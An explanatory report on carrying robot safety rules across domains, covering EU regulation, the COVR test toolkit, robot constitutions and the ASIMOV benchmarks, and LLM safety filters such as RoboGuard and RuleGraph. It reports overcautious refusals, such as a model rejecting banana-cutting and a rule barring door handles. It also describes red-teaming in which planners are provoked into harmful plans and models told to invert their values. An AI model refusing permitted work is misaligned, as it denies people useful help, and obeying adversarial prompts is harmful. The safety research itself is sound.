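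Medical devices stay in Section A, and the high-risk requirements for products in that section apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU can limit these requirements where medical law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to work out the details, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A company that uses the same AI model to detect people near a factory arm and near a surgical arm will have to follow different rules for each.

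The change arose from a dispute over whether AI safety needs general rules. The European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated products, including medical devices, because a second set of rules would duplicate work and raise costs, as Caroli (2026) explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. The final deal removed only machinery from the directly applicable regime.

Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap until the Commission adds AI requirements to machinery law, which it has until August 2028 to do. In the article's hypothetical example, a forklift doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a worker. Without a record of what the system detected, nobody can find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

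The article probably overstates the gap, because the Machinery Regulation as adopted in 2023 already requires an outside body to assess safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. But the article's point about records is a good argument for a general rule, since investigators need records after an accident in a warehouse or a hospital. Specialists in each domain should decide how well a system has to detect workers in bright vests or patients under sheets.

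### Safety skills for every domain

From 2018 to 2021, an EU project called COVR tried to organise safety testing around what a robot has to do instead of where it works. Five research institutes took part, led by the Danish Technological Institute. *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, a paper from the project, explains that companies now use the same arm in manufacturing, logistics, rehabilitation and farming, but the standards are organised by domain, and new uses may have no standard at all.

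The project's central idea is the safety skill, an ability of the whole robot system to reduce a particular risk. Examples are "maintain a safe distance", "limit physical interaction energy" and "limit range of movement". Designers can choose the technique for achieving each skill. To limit collision energy, a designer may slow the arm, make it lighter or pad it, and the same kind of test can show whether the result is good enough.

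The researchers identified the skills by collecting safety functions from existing standards and by analysing hazards for many combinations of robot types in six domains: manufacturing, rehabilitation, agriculture, civil uses, logistics and the home. The analysis did not cover surgery as a domain.

Fraunhofer IFF's *COVR* page describes the skills as "valid across domains", which is true in the sense that engineers can define and test them in any domain. But not every robot should have every skill. A rehabilitation robot strapped to a patient's leg cannot keep a safe distance from the patient, although it may need to keep one from the therapist. Designers still have to choose each robot's skills through a risk assessment of its actual task.

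For each useful combination of a skill and a type of robot, the project planned one or more protocols, or step-by-step instructions for a test. A protocol describes the behaviour to check, the test conditions, the equipment, the measurements and how to report them. The pass limit comes from a standard or, if no standard sets one, from the manufacturer. By design, the protocols contain no limits of their own, so an engineer can keep the test and change the limit.

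In one trial, the researchers made a UR10, a common collaborative arm, hit an instrument that imitates the springiness of the human body. They simulated blows to the breastbone, the abdomen and the back of the hand at three points in the workspace. They raised the speed in small steps and compared the forces with the limits in ISO/TS 15066 to find the highest permissible speed for each case.

Another trial, in a shop setting, tested Stockbot, a mobile robot that checks stock while customers are around. The standard protocol places a cylinder in a mobile robot's path and measures how far away the robot stops. Stockbot is meant to drive around obstacles, so the testers changed the protocol and used a tracking system to measure how close it came to the cylinder. The cylinders included matt black, bright red, mirrored and transparent ones, because surfaces affect what sensors detect. Stockbot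 passed, but the test didn't include anything running towards the robot, as a child might. The required distance also came from the project's own risk assessment, so the result depends on that assessment's assumptions about customers.

### Protocols tied to a domain

The published protocols are less general than the skills. StandICT.eu's *COVR* list contains 31 of them. Four tests for collisions with a robot arm cover only manufacturing, and a test for the distance between an arm and a person covers manufacturing and logistics. Three tests of range of movement are for rehabilitation robots. *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, by contrast, describes the protocols' conditions of use as general.

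Some of these restrictions make sense. For example, a collision test compares the force of impact with what a person can tolerate, and the available limits are for workers. Another range-of-movement test checks that no part of an arm crosses a vertical plane. Its description names no domain, and it needs only geometry, so it should work in a factory or a clinic. But this doesn't explain every restriction. The distance test measures how quickly and within what distance an arm stops, which could also be measured in a hospital. The test may have been tried only in factories and warehouses.

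### What rehabilitation robots lack

Bessler and colleagues, who include COVR researchers, examined how far the approach works for robots that move or support a patient's body. They started from their earlier review of stationary gait trainers, which help patients practise walking on the spot. Studies of these machines reported about 17 adverse events per 100 people trained, most often affecting the skin and other soft tissue or muscles, bones and joints. They used this and other evidence on rehabilitation robots to identify five hazards, which they matched to four safety skills.

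| Hazard | Possible injuries | Safety skill |
|---|---|---|
| Too much pressure from a cuff, strap or harness | Bruises, pressure ulcers | Limit restraining energy |
| Forces that rub or stretch the skin | Blisters, abrasions | Limit restraining energy |
| A robot joint out of line with the patient's joint | Joint pain, fractures | Maintain proper alignment |
| Movement beyond the joint's natural range | Joint injuries, muscle strain | Limit range of movement |
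| Collision with a therapist or bystander | Bruises | Limit physical interaction energy |

Only the collision hazard closely resembles the hazard that industrial contact limits address. Those limits might be suitable for a therapist, who is a healthy adult at work, but Bessler and colleagues reject applying limits from non-medical standards to patients. Methods from those standards can be adapted, however.

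The industrial limits are for brief, accidental contact, but a cuff presses on the body throughout a session. Bessler and colleagues cite evidence that pressure at half the pain threshold becomes painful after a few minutes. They also report that the acceptable pressure from a cuff around a limb is probably about one-twentieth of the pain threshold for pressure at a single point. Using the single-point value for a cuff would therefore allow far too much pressure.

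Patients also differ from healthy volunteers. In one review, healthy people began to feel pain from a cuff at 16 to 34 kilopascals, while in another, people with chronic pain began to feel it at about 10 to 18. A cuff at 20 kilopascals might therefore pass a test with volunteers and still hurt many patients. More recent experiments had people stand and walk while wearing cuffs, but applied the pressure for only 60 seconds.

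For forces that rub the skin, the available limits fall from about 40–45 kilopascals at 3 minutes to 25–30 kilopascals at 23 minutes. These limits come from research on blisters in people and from tests on pig skin, which is thicker than human skin. Bessler and colleagues want clearly lower limits for patients, because even a blister can lead to complications and a session may last longer than 23 minutes.

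Measuring the forces is also difficult. A sensor between the cuff and the skin adds a layer that changes the contact, and thin sensors have left marks on people's skin. Testers can't directly measure the load on a living patient's bones and joints, so they need a dummy limb. Many robot knees are simple hinges, but a human knee shifts as it bends. If the dummy's knee is also a simple hinge, it stays aligned with the robot's knee, and the test misses the misalignment it was meant to find.

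### What became of the toolkit

COVR put its protocols on a free website, the COVR Toolkit, which also has advice on risk assessment and a way to look up relevant laws and standards. The project gave more than five million euros to outside groups, partly to try out the Toolkit, and funded 60 experiments with over 100 partner organisations. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists four versions of the Toolkit and a final one, released after a third-party review.

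In a press release on Exoskeleton Report (2021), an automation specialist at the biotechnology company Chr. Hansen said the toolkit provided expertise that other sources had not. *An online toolkit for applications featuring collaborative robots* (2023), a journal article published after the project ended, presents three cases in which outside groups used it. These cases show that people other than the developers can follow the instructions. To find out whether the toolkit prevents injuries, researchers would have to compare accidents at places that use it with accidents at similar places that don't.

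Factory engineers now have to take force and pressure measurements like those in COVR's collision tests. Rehabilitation engineers still lacked basic data when Bessler completed the doctoral thesis *Safety first in rehabilitation robots*. In its experiments, misalignment significantly changed the load on a dummy's knee, and repeated pressure from a cuff became more uncomfortable over time. People also differed considerably in what they found comfortable, so a single pressure limit may not suit every patient, even within one clinic.

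## Can one set of written rules guide robots in every setting?

Committees write safety standards for engineers, who build the requirements into hardware and software. As recently as 2009, roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" When a robot runs on a language model, developers can now also write rules in plain English and put them at the start of the model's prompt. A list of such rules is called a robot constitution.

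A constitution seems like an easy way to carry safety rules from one domain to another, because the same text can go into any robot with a suitable model. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, some written by people and others generated by AI. They measured how often a model using each one agreed with people about what a robot should do.

### Rules from altered pictures

Asimov started from general principles, whereas Sermanet and colleagues worked towards them from particular situations. They took still frames from videos that one-armed mobile robots and people wearing head-mounted cameras had recorded in ordinary homes and offices.

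The scenes contained nothing dangerous, so the researchers used AI models to add danger. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google vision-language model, suggested a change to each picture, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator drew it in. From the altered picture, Gemini produced several contexts, each specifying the kind of robot and what it is doing. For each context, it wrote harmless, helpful and harmful instructions, along with rules that would prevent the harm. The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

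With this method, nobody has to stage a dangerous scene with real people. But the rules depend on what the pictures show and what the model adds to them. A picture of an office with a child or chainsaw added is unlikely to lead to a rule that a robot should keep its gripper away from the sterile area around an open wound.

The process produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly the same. The researchers tried picking some at random and having a language model sort and summarise them, which turned 765 rules into 306. A third method, auto-merge, worked best. It goes through the rules one at a time and adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict with the rest.

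People then review the text and adapt it to the place where the robot will work. A factory could add its rule about freezing near people, and a hospital could leave it out. Sermanet and colleagues use this example to illustrate the editing step and did not compare the two versions in a test. The automatic part of the process has no step that checks whether a rule suits a particular site, so someone who knows the site has to do that.

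### Amending a rule by breaking it

Written rules fail in cases their writers didn't think of. To find such cases, Sermanet and colleagues have a language model invent a situation in which following a rule leads to a bad result, and then amend the rule to handle it. The model repeats these steps until it finds no further cases or reaches a set number of rounds.

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, allowing a human to come to harm. A robot therefore breaks the law if it performs life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient, and also if it refuses. Amending the law to "minimise harm" lets the robot perform the surgery.

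However, a robot cannot work out which cuts are justified from "minimise harm" alone. It also needs to know the diagnosis, the surgical plan, the risks of waiting and what the patient has agreed to. The amended law fits more domains than the original because it leaves more of the decision to the person or machine applying it.

After ten rounds, the rules tend to be general and wordy. In the next test, amending helped some constitutions a great deal and harmed others.

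### General rules against specific ones

Each test question gives the model a context, an instruction and often a picture, and the model must decide whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that match human voters' judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. Guessing gives about 50 per cent.

Sermanet and colleagues ran the test twice. The second time, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution strictly. They did this to see how much of the guidance came from the constitution rather than the model's own values. All results in the table are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

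| Constitution | Characters | Normal model | Inverted judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from pictures | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
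| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

With a normal model, the two-line constitution did slightly better than the longest one. The 1.1-point gap is about 13 of the benchmark's 1,140 human-labelled questions, so it could easily be chance. Even with only the three words "Do no harm", the model scored 86.3 per cent. Most of the normal score therefore seems to come from what the model already knows.

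When the model had to invert its judgement, its score fell 27.5 points with the two-line text but only 6.8 with the longest. A rule about being a good person relies on the model's idea of good. Sermanet and colleagues contrast it with "Do not exit the fenced area", which a model can check without any idea of good or bad. They conclude that specific rules protect better against a model with bad values, though they call the link between specificity and these scores loose.

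The test doesn't separate specificity from other differences, though. The picture rules and the science-fiction rules in the table are almost the same length, yet the science-fiction rules scored 15.5 points higher under inversion. Many of the science-fiction rules are quite general, such as the rule to disobey harmful orders even from an authority figure. Some of the test questions also come from science fiction, which may have raised their score. The longest constitution had been through ten rounds of amendment, which the researchers say makes rules more general, so it is long and detailed but not simply a list of specific rules.

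Amending raised the average for a set of 32 picture rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent after five rounds, but lowered the average for Asimov's laws. This may be because exceptions and phrases such as "minimise harm" require judgement, and an inverted model supplies the wrong judgement.

The experiment does not show that specific rules transfer. The fence rule still works under inversion because it refers to a particular fence, but it gives a robot no guidance in a home or hospital without one. The specificity that makes a rule robust against a bad model can therefore limit it to one site. Sermanet and colleagues recognise this and suggest the fence rule for a factory and more general rules for a robot with many uses.

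Inverted judgement is also unusual. A robot's model is more likely to overlook a hazard or misread a scene than to prefer harm, and a long constitution may not help if the model doesn't detect a child behind a door.

The longest text also has practical drawbacks. It has nearly 300,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, about the length of a short novel. The model has to process all of it whenever it checks an instruction, which slows the robot down. People also have to review it, and one of the main arguments for writing the rules in English is that people can read and change them. The 32 science-fiction rules are 24 times shorter and score only two points lower on average. Even this comparison probably makes the winners look better than they are, because the researchers picked them from 339 candidates by their scores on the same questions.

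### From home pictures to injury records

The study's best evidence of transfer comes from a different set of questions. Sermanet and colleagues took short accident reports from a US system that collects them from about 100 hospital emergency departments, and used Gemini to turn them into scenarios with safe and unsafe actions. The rules in the constitutions came only from the home and office pictures, not from these reports or questions.

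Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 89.7 per cent of these questions without a constitution, and on 94.7 per cent with a constitution of six rules drawn from the pictures. The same rules raised agreement from 90.6 to 93.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had not written them.

The set is small, with 50 contexts and 319 instructions, of which only 163 have human labels. Gemini's five-point gain is about eight answers. For a score near 90 per cent on 163 questions, the usual margin of error is four to five points in each direction. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this margin suggests because Gemini answered the same questions both times, but eight answers is still a small difference.

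The two scores also come from different questions. The researchers asked the model without a constitution whether the instruction was desirable, and asked the model with one whether the instruction violated it. They acknowledge that the first question is more ambiguous and puts the model without rules at a disadvantage.

It is fairer to compare the six rules with other constitutions, because the question is then the same. With Asimov's laws, Gemini scored 87.6 per cent, less than with no rules, so the new question alone doesn't explain the improvement. With a one-line constitution from the AI company Anthropic, which asks for what is best for humanity, Gemini scored 91.1 per cent, about six answers fewer than with the six rules. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.0 per cent with Asimov's laws, only about two answers fewer than with the six rules.

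The hospital records can also make the transfer look larger than it was. Hospitals treated the injuries, but the accidents used as examples in the paper happened elsewhere, to a man slicing carrots without a guard, a woman standing on a chair to reach a shelf, and someone mowing a steep slope. Most of the questions are about what the person should do and involve no robot. The result suggests that rules from pictures of everyday life also help with everyday accidents described in words, but it doesn't show that they would help a robot on a hospital ward.

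### The banana and the door handle

In a live test, a model monitored a video call and checked instructions against a constitution. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and rejected the cut when a hand lay on the cutting board instead. In another trial, it rejected cutting the banana because it classified the fruit as a fragile item that the constitution protected.

A rule against damaging fragile things is sensible for glasses and vases. It fails for a banana, which people want to cut up, because it doesn't account for purpose. A similar mistake could occur in surgery, where the surgeon has to cut skin, which is easily damaged. The model also rejected cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count this as an error because people disagree about whether using animals for food is acceptable.

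Another generated rule was "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". In an office, this would make a mobile robot nearly useless. The researchers point out that a healthcare facility that requires a human supervisor at all times might want this rule. A developer therefore needs to know where the robot will work before deleting the rule as a mistake.

Sermanet and colleagues decline to propose a universal constitution because laws, cultures and ways of running an institution differ, and nobody can predict every case. They want each organisation to adapt its constitution and check it with the people it will affect. A hospital would therefore need to consult its patients even if factory workers had already voted for the same rules.

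Rules that people agree on in every place and culture could still form a common core, with local rules added to it. To identify that core, researchers would have to collect judgements from many countries and types of workplace, which the study did not attempt. Even high agreement would not prove that a rule is general, because people may approve of "keep away from people" while picturing a factory.

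### Limits that depend on the robot's body

Google has since replaced the models in these tests, and its researchers have made the questions harder. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0 and used it to test the leading models of September 2025. The new version covers rare injuries better and adds video and physical constraints, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on its robot models.

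The benchmark has three parts. The first contains 319 written scenarios based on injury records, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury correctly 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were less accurate at predicting the effect of an action, with the best models reaching 74 per cent.

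The second part tests models on 287 short AI-generated videos. Among other tasks, they identify the last moment when a robot could still prevent an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so an answer counted as correct could still come too late for a robot near people to prevent an injury.

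The third part comes closest to testing general rules combined with local details. The model receives a picture and a limit specific to one robot, and must point to the objects that robot may handle. One robot can lift up to 10 kg with each arm, must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and cannot lift anything heavier. The general rule, "lift only what you can hold", is the same for every robot, and the developer supplies the weight limits.

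Jindal and colleagues found that models broke these limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. A model can go wrong when estimating an object's weight from a picture, comparing it with the limit or pointing to the right place. In one example, a model had to point to objects that were not hot from friction. It recognised a smoking, glowing rope as dangerous but pointed to it because it had misinterpreted the task as finding what broke the rule. Separating general rules from local numbers is not enough if the model can't apply the numbers to the objects in an image.

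The models did not do much worse on questions about grippers than on the rest, although the researchers see these questions as the models' main weakness. Gripper questions make up 23 per cent of the 164 questions and account for 26 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 seems to have done worse on the "safety and special conditions" category, which makes up 10 per cent of the questions and accounts for 15 per cent of its violations. That category has only 17 questions, so this could be chance.

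Jindal and colleagues gave a Gemini robotics model extra training on 200 examples, teaching it to list every object in the picture, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then point. After this training, it broke fewer limits than any other model they tested. The training examples came from the same process as the test questions, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other kinds of limits, such as rules about touching patients.

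### Testing when a robot should stop

The first two benchmarks mostly test how a model judges situations presented in text, images or video. On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can control whole humanoid robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) also announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a new benchmark that tests a reasoning model in charge of a second model that moves the robot.

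Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities the benchmark covers. The model should refuse tasks that break operating limits. It should intervene, for example with a protective stop, when hardware fails or a person is dangerously close. It should keep the movement model away from tasks that are infeasible or too unfamiliar. It should ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

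These abilities apply in any domain if they are described in general terms. Phrases such as "unsafe human proximity" make this difficult. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and automatically resumes work once the area is clear. Parada calls stopping when people come too close a key requirement of standards for robots that work alongside them.

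The factory rule is to stop until the area around the robot is clear, but on a hospital ward the area around a care robot may never be clear. A test that rewards every stop near a person would give a good score to a robot that can't help anyone out of bed. A hospital version would have to distinguish between people the robot should avoid and people it has to touch.

Whether the automatic restart is appropriate also depends on the site. In the Siemens humanoid cell, an operator had to check the area and confirm the reset, because someone might be where the sensors could not detect them. Without that confirmation, the model is responsible for checking that the area is clear.

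Parada's announcement gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. Hansen and Xu report that, in the company's own results, its new model did better than its predecessor and other leading models on two other safety tests, one of physical limits and one of detecting nearby people.

Even a model with an excellent score could fail far more often than machinery standards allow. If a model stops correctly 99 times out of 100 and people approach the robot 100 times a day, it would fail about once a day. A safety function at performance level d may fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. Google DeepMind does not rely on the model alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover.

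### How much surgery and industry the tests contain

| Version | Main material | Surgery | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV (March 2025) | Home and office pictures, injury records, science fiction | No category | No category, though invented contexts include jobs such as demolition and recycling |
| ASIMOV-2.0 (September 2025) | Injury records, AI-generated videos, limits of particular robots | No category; sterility appears as an example | Limits inspired by industrial robot standards |
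| ASIMOV-Agentic (July 2026) | Operating limits, faults, nearby people, unclear tasks | Not among the listed abilities | Protective stops, as in industrial practice |

Sermanet and colleagues suggested that future constitutions could draw on industrial robot standards, but did not use them in their own. Jindal and colleagues used ISO 10218-1 and ISO/TS 15066 as inspiration for their list of limits. The list covers payload, grippers, heat and the space a robot may move in, but has no category for how hard a robot may press on a person or how far from people it must stay.

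The operating rules include sterility, with the example of avoiding objects on the floor. That rule also makes sense in a kitchen, but it covers very little of what sterility means in surgery. Two pairs of scissors on a tray can look identical even though someone has touched one with an unsterile glove, so a model can't tell from a single picture which one is contaminated. It would need a record of what has happened to each instrument.

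Tests by other groups don't fill the gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several safety tests for robots and finds that they are mostly set in simulated households. One of them, AGENTSAFE, contains 8,100 hazardous instructions grouped by Asimov's three laws. Even models that were good at perceiving the scene refused almost none of the instructions.

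Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the uses and limits of the company's new reasoning model, forbids using it in safety-critical applications, including healthcare and transportation. The ban covers any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That clearly excludes surgery and probably also a factory arm strong enough to crush a hand, at least if the arm's safety depends on the model.

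Some people outside Google want stricter limits on what a benchmark can justify. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, call ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient and propose separate approval for each robot, type of task and site. Their company, Wybe Labs, is developing the certification scheme they recommend, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. They also overstate the evidence by claiming that ASIMOV-2.0 shows models failing to recognise that they lack the authority to give a care-home resident insulin, when that benchmark's constraint test measured whether models pointed to objects a robot could safely handle.

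Eide and Holt do include an explicit rule about transfer. They rank environments from controlled industrial sites through certified institutions to private homes, and do not count evidence from a lower rank at a higher one. A robot with a good record in a warehouse would need new approval for a hospital, and again for a home. This is a sensible precaution for robots that fetch and carry, because homes are less controlled than warehouses. It works less well for surgery, which takes place in a tightly controlled institution but has hazards that a robot would not meet in a warehouse or a home. A household robot may have operated safely for years without ever handling a sterile instrument.

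## How can a robot's software keep general rules apart from local knowledge?

A robot that moves from a warehouse to a hospital could keep the rules that hold in both places if its software stored them separately from the facts about each site. The software would then have to apply the rules to those facts. A robot can't follow the rule "Keep sharp tools away from people" until it knows which objects are sharp, where the people are and how many centimetres count as "away". Roboticists call this grounding. With a robot constitution, the model that reads the text usually does the grounding. Several recent designs use a separate part of the software for it, and they differ mainly in who supplies the local facts.

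### One rule in two places

Engineers can write safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". A rule for a kitchen or a warehouse might be:

G(sharp → ¬near)

Here "sharp" is true while the robot holds a sharp tool, and "near" is true while the tool is within a set distance of a person. The formula means that whenever the robot holds a sharp tool, the tool is not near anyone. A program can check a plan against the formula one step at a time. If the robot plans to pick up a knife, carry it close past the cook and put it in a drawer, the program finds the violation in the second step before the robot moves.

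A surgical robot needs an exception:

G((sharp ∧ near) → (at_site ∧ enabled))

"At_site" is true while the tool's tip is inside the region the surgeon plans to cut. "Enabled" is true while the surgeon holds down a switch, like the handle on the Acrobot knee-surgery robot. The blade may come near a person only while both are true.

Because "near" covers everyone in the room, this exception would also allow the blade to cut an assistant's finger inside the planned region. A real system would need one condition for the patient and another for the staff.

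The local facts in these formulas are the list of sharp tools, the distance, the planned region and the signal from the switch. The surgical formula is the strict one with one added exception, so any plan that passes the strict formula also passes the surgical one.

### Letting a model write the local rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, a safety filter for robots whose plans come from a language model. A designer gives RoboGuard a few rules in English and a list of the robot's commands, such as "go to". The robot builds a map as it drives around, recording the regions it can reach and the objects and people in them. A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule in turn and writes temporal-logic constraints. For example, if the map shows a construction area in region 1, "avoid hazardous areas"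 might become G(¬goto(region_1)), which means "never go to region 1".

This second model doesn't receive the user's instruction, so a user can't prompt it to drop a rule. An ordinary program then checks the planner's proposed steps against the constraints and rejects any plan that breaks them. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the constraints, so the system's safety depends on how accurate the constraints are.

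In the main simulation, the researchers provoked the planner into proposing harmful plans. The robot accepted 92.3 per cent of them without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with RoboGuard, while still completing all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot given 35 harmful instructions, RoboGuard cut the figure from 100 per cent to zero. In one set of simulated offices, the share of harmful plans accepted rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent when the second model wrote its constraints without step-by-step reasoning.

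Ravichandran and colleagues also changed the rules. The three standard rules are to respect privacy, not harm others, and stay away from hazardous areas. For a simulated disaster in a large building, they dropped the privacy rule, because the robot has to find victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. For a simulated construction site, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas, because the robot has to cross them. RoboGuard let through one harmful plan, or 2.5 per cent of them, compared with 97.5 per cent without it. The robot also completed every safe task, such as finding out whether anyone in the building was hurt.

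This shows that a designer can replace the rules without rebuilding the software. However, people chose suitable rules for each site, and the harmful plans were the kinds those rules cover. The test did not include a robot that arrives at a disaster with its office rules, which might stop it from searching private rooms for victims.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, found that RoboGuard's model sometimes writes the wrong constraint. In one case, a robot was told to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. The model wrote G(¬switchoff(oven)), which forbids the robot from turning the oven off. The general rules were sound, but the local version of them prevented the robot from removing the hazard. In their experiments, every harmful plan that RoboGuard let through came from this kind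 of error.

The RuleGraph system starts from six principles that are the same everywhere, covering privacy, other people's property and spaces, physical harm, hazardous conditions, careful handling of objects, and keeping exits clear. Before the system receives an instruction, a language model turns the principles into rules for the objects present and the robot's skills, such as "never touch a person if you are holding knife_1". The system keeps these rules in English. When an instruction arrives, it selects the relevant rules, splits the instruction into parts and sets aside any parts that are harmful.

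RuleGraph then makes a separate plan for each relevant rule. A judge model checks each plan against its rule, and the planner revises it up to seven times. The system combines the plans in pairs and checks each combination against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies all the relevant rules. If this fails, the system changes the goal or refuses the instruction.

Taheri and colleagues tested it on 97 long instructions set in real building layouts, to which they had added hazardous objects. Most instructions mixed legitimate requests with a harmful one. A correct response had to leave out the harmful request and complete the rest.

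| System | Harmful result | Fully correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| RuleGraph with one plan for all rules | 2.1% | 67.0% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set, so its score does not come from refusing everything. With zero harmful results in 97 trials, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. The comparison also favours RuleGraph, because RoboGuard accepts or rejects a plan as a whole and was not designed to keep the harmless parts.

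After RuleGraph selects the relevant rules, it removes any that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible, which would be risky in surgery. If the model judged an incision to be legitimate, it could entirely remove the rule against touching a person with a knife. The surgical formula above keeps the rule and makes the exception depend on a planned site and a surgeon's switch.

### Labelling hazards in advance

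People can also write the local rules' form beforehand and leave only the names of objects to be filled in. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, do this in a system for testing AI-driven robots in simulated homes. Two experts, one labelling and one checking, built a database that gives types of objects properties such as "dangerous appliance", "sophisticated electronics" or "liquid". Four experts then wrote templates that use these properties instead of particular objects:

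G(ON(dangerous appliance) → F(OFF(dangerous appliance)))

If the robot switches on a dangerous appliance, it must eventually switch it off. When the system loads a home with a stove and a washing machine, it produces one version of this rule for each. Someone who wants to add a new object only has to label it.

Zhan and colleagues expect the labels to transfer between domains because they describe objects rather than particular situations. The labels may well transfer, but the templates rely on assumptions about homes. A hospital ventilator is an appliance that can cause harm, and if it had the same label, the template would require the robot to switch it off at some point, even with a patient attached. A hospital would have to check each template as well as each label.

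SENTINEL tests a robot's model at three levels: its translation of the safety rules from English into temporal logic, its plan, and the movements that result when the simulator carries out the plan. On 91 long household tasks, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, translated 84.5 per cent of the rules correctly, while some small models got almost none right.

The models translated some types of rule much less accurately than others. GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3 per cent of the rules about the order of actions, but only 36.7 per cent of those about states to avoid. Among rules about states to avoid, the models did worse on conditional prohibitions, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", than on unconditional ones. Rules with local exceptions have even more conditions. The strict rule about sharp tools has one condition and the surgical version adds two more, so a person should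 probably write and check the surgical version.

A correct plan can still lead to an unsafe movement. GPT-5.5's household plans were safe in 89.9 per cent of cases, but only 67.3 per cent of its runs were safe in the simulator that models physical movement. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to imprecise details, such as coordinates that send the robot along a dangerous path, and to motion controllers that lack their own safeguards. Part of the gap may also come from the tasks, because the second test used a different simulator and 211 other scenes.

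The results of Zhan and colleagues also raise a question about how reliable RuleGraph's language-model judges are. When they had Claude Opus 4.7 judge simulated runs, it missed the hazard or identified the wrong one in nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe runs. Feedback from the logic checker raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for feedback from the judge. RuleGraph's judge has an easier task, because it compares a written plan with explicit rules, but a hospital that relied on such a judge would still want to test it separately.

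### Limits on movement

Temporal logic describes whether a condition is true, which suits a rule about where a knife may go better than one about how fast an arm may swing. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be suitable when the robot's dynamics are critical to safety. The layer that Tölle and colleagues added to their air-hockey robot works directly on movement. It needs two things from an engineer. One is a model of how the robot moves:

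ṡ = f(s) + B(s)a

s is the state of the robot, including its joint positions, ṡ is how fast that state changes, and a is the movement the AI model proposes. f and B describe the arm. The engineer also has to write each limit as a function g(s) that must not rise above zero. For example, if the elbow must stay at least 10 centimetres above the table and is h metres above it, then g(s) = 0.1 − h.

As a simplified example, suppose the elbow is exactly 10 centimetres above the table and the model's output would move it sideways at 0.3 m/s and down at 0.2 m/s. The layer removes the downward part and keeps the sideways part, so the resulting movement is permitted.

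This separates the robot's body from its surroundings. An engineer has to replace f and B to use the same layer on a different arm, but only has to change g to move the same arm to a different table. The AI model needs no retraining in either case.

In the air-hockey test, the robot also scored more goals with the safety layer than without it. Tölle and colleagues published this result as a graph without exact figures. They suggest that vision-language models could eventually write the limits, but so far researchers have used such models only to add simple limits, such as keeping a cup upright, to an existing list.

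| Design | What stays fixed | What is local | Who supplies the local part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | The checking program, and the English rules until a designer changes them | Constraints on regions and objects in the map | A language model |
| SENTINEL | Hazard labels and rule templates | The objects present | The simulator's list of objects |
| RuleGraph | Six principles | Rules for the objects present and the robot's skills | A language model |
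| Safety layer for movement | The method of converting movements | A model of the arm, and the limits of the table and task | An engineer |

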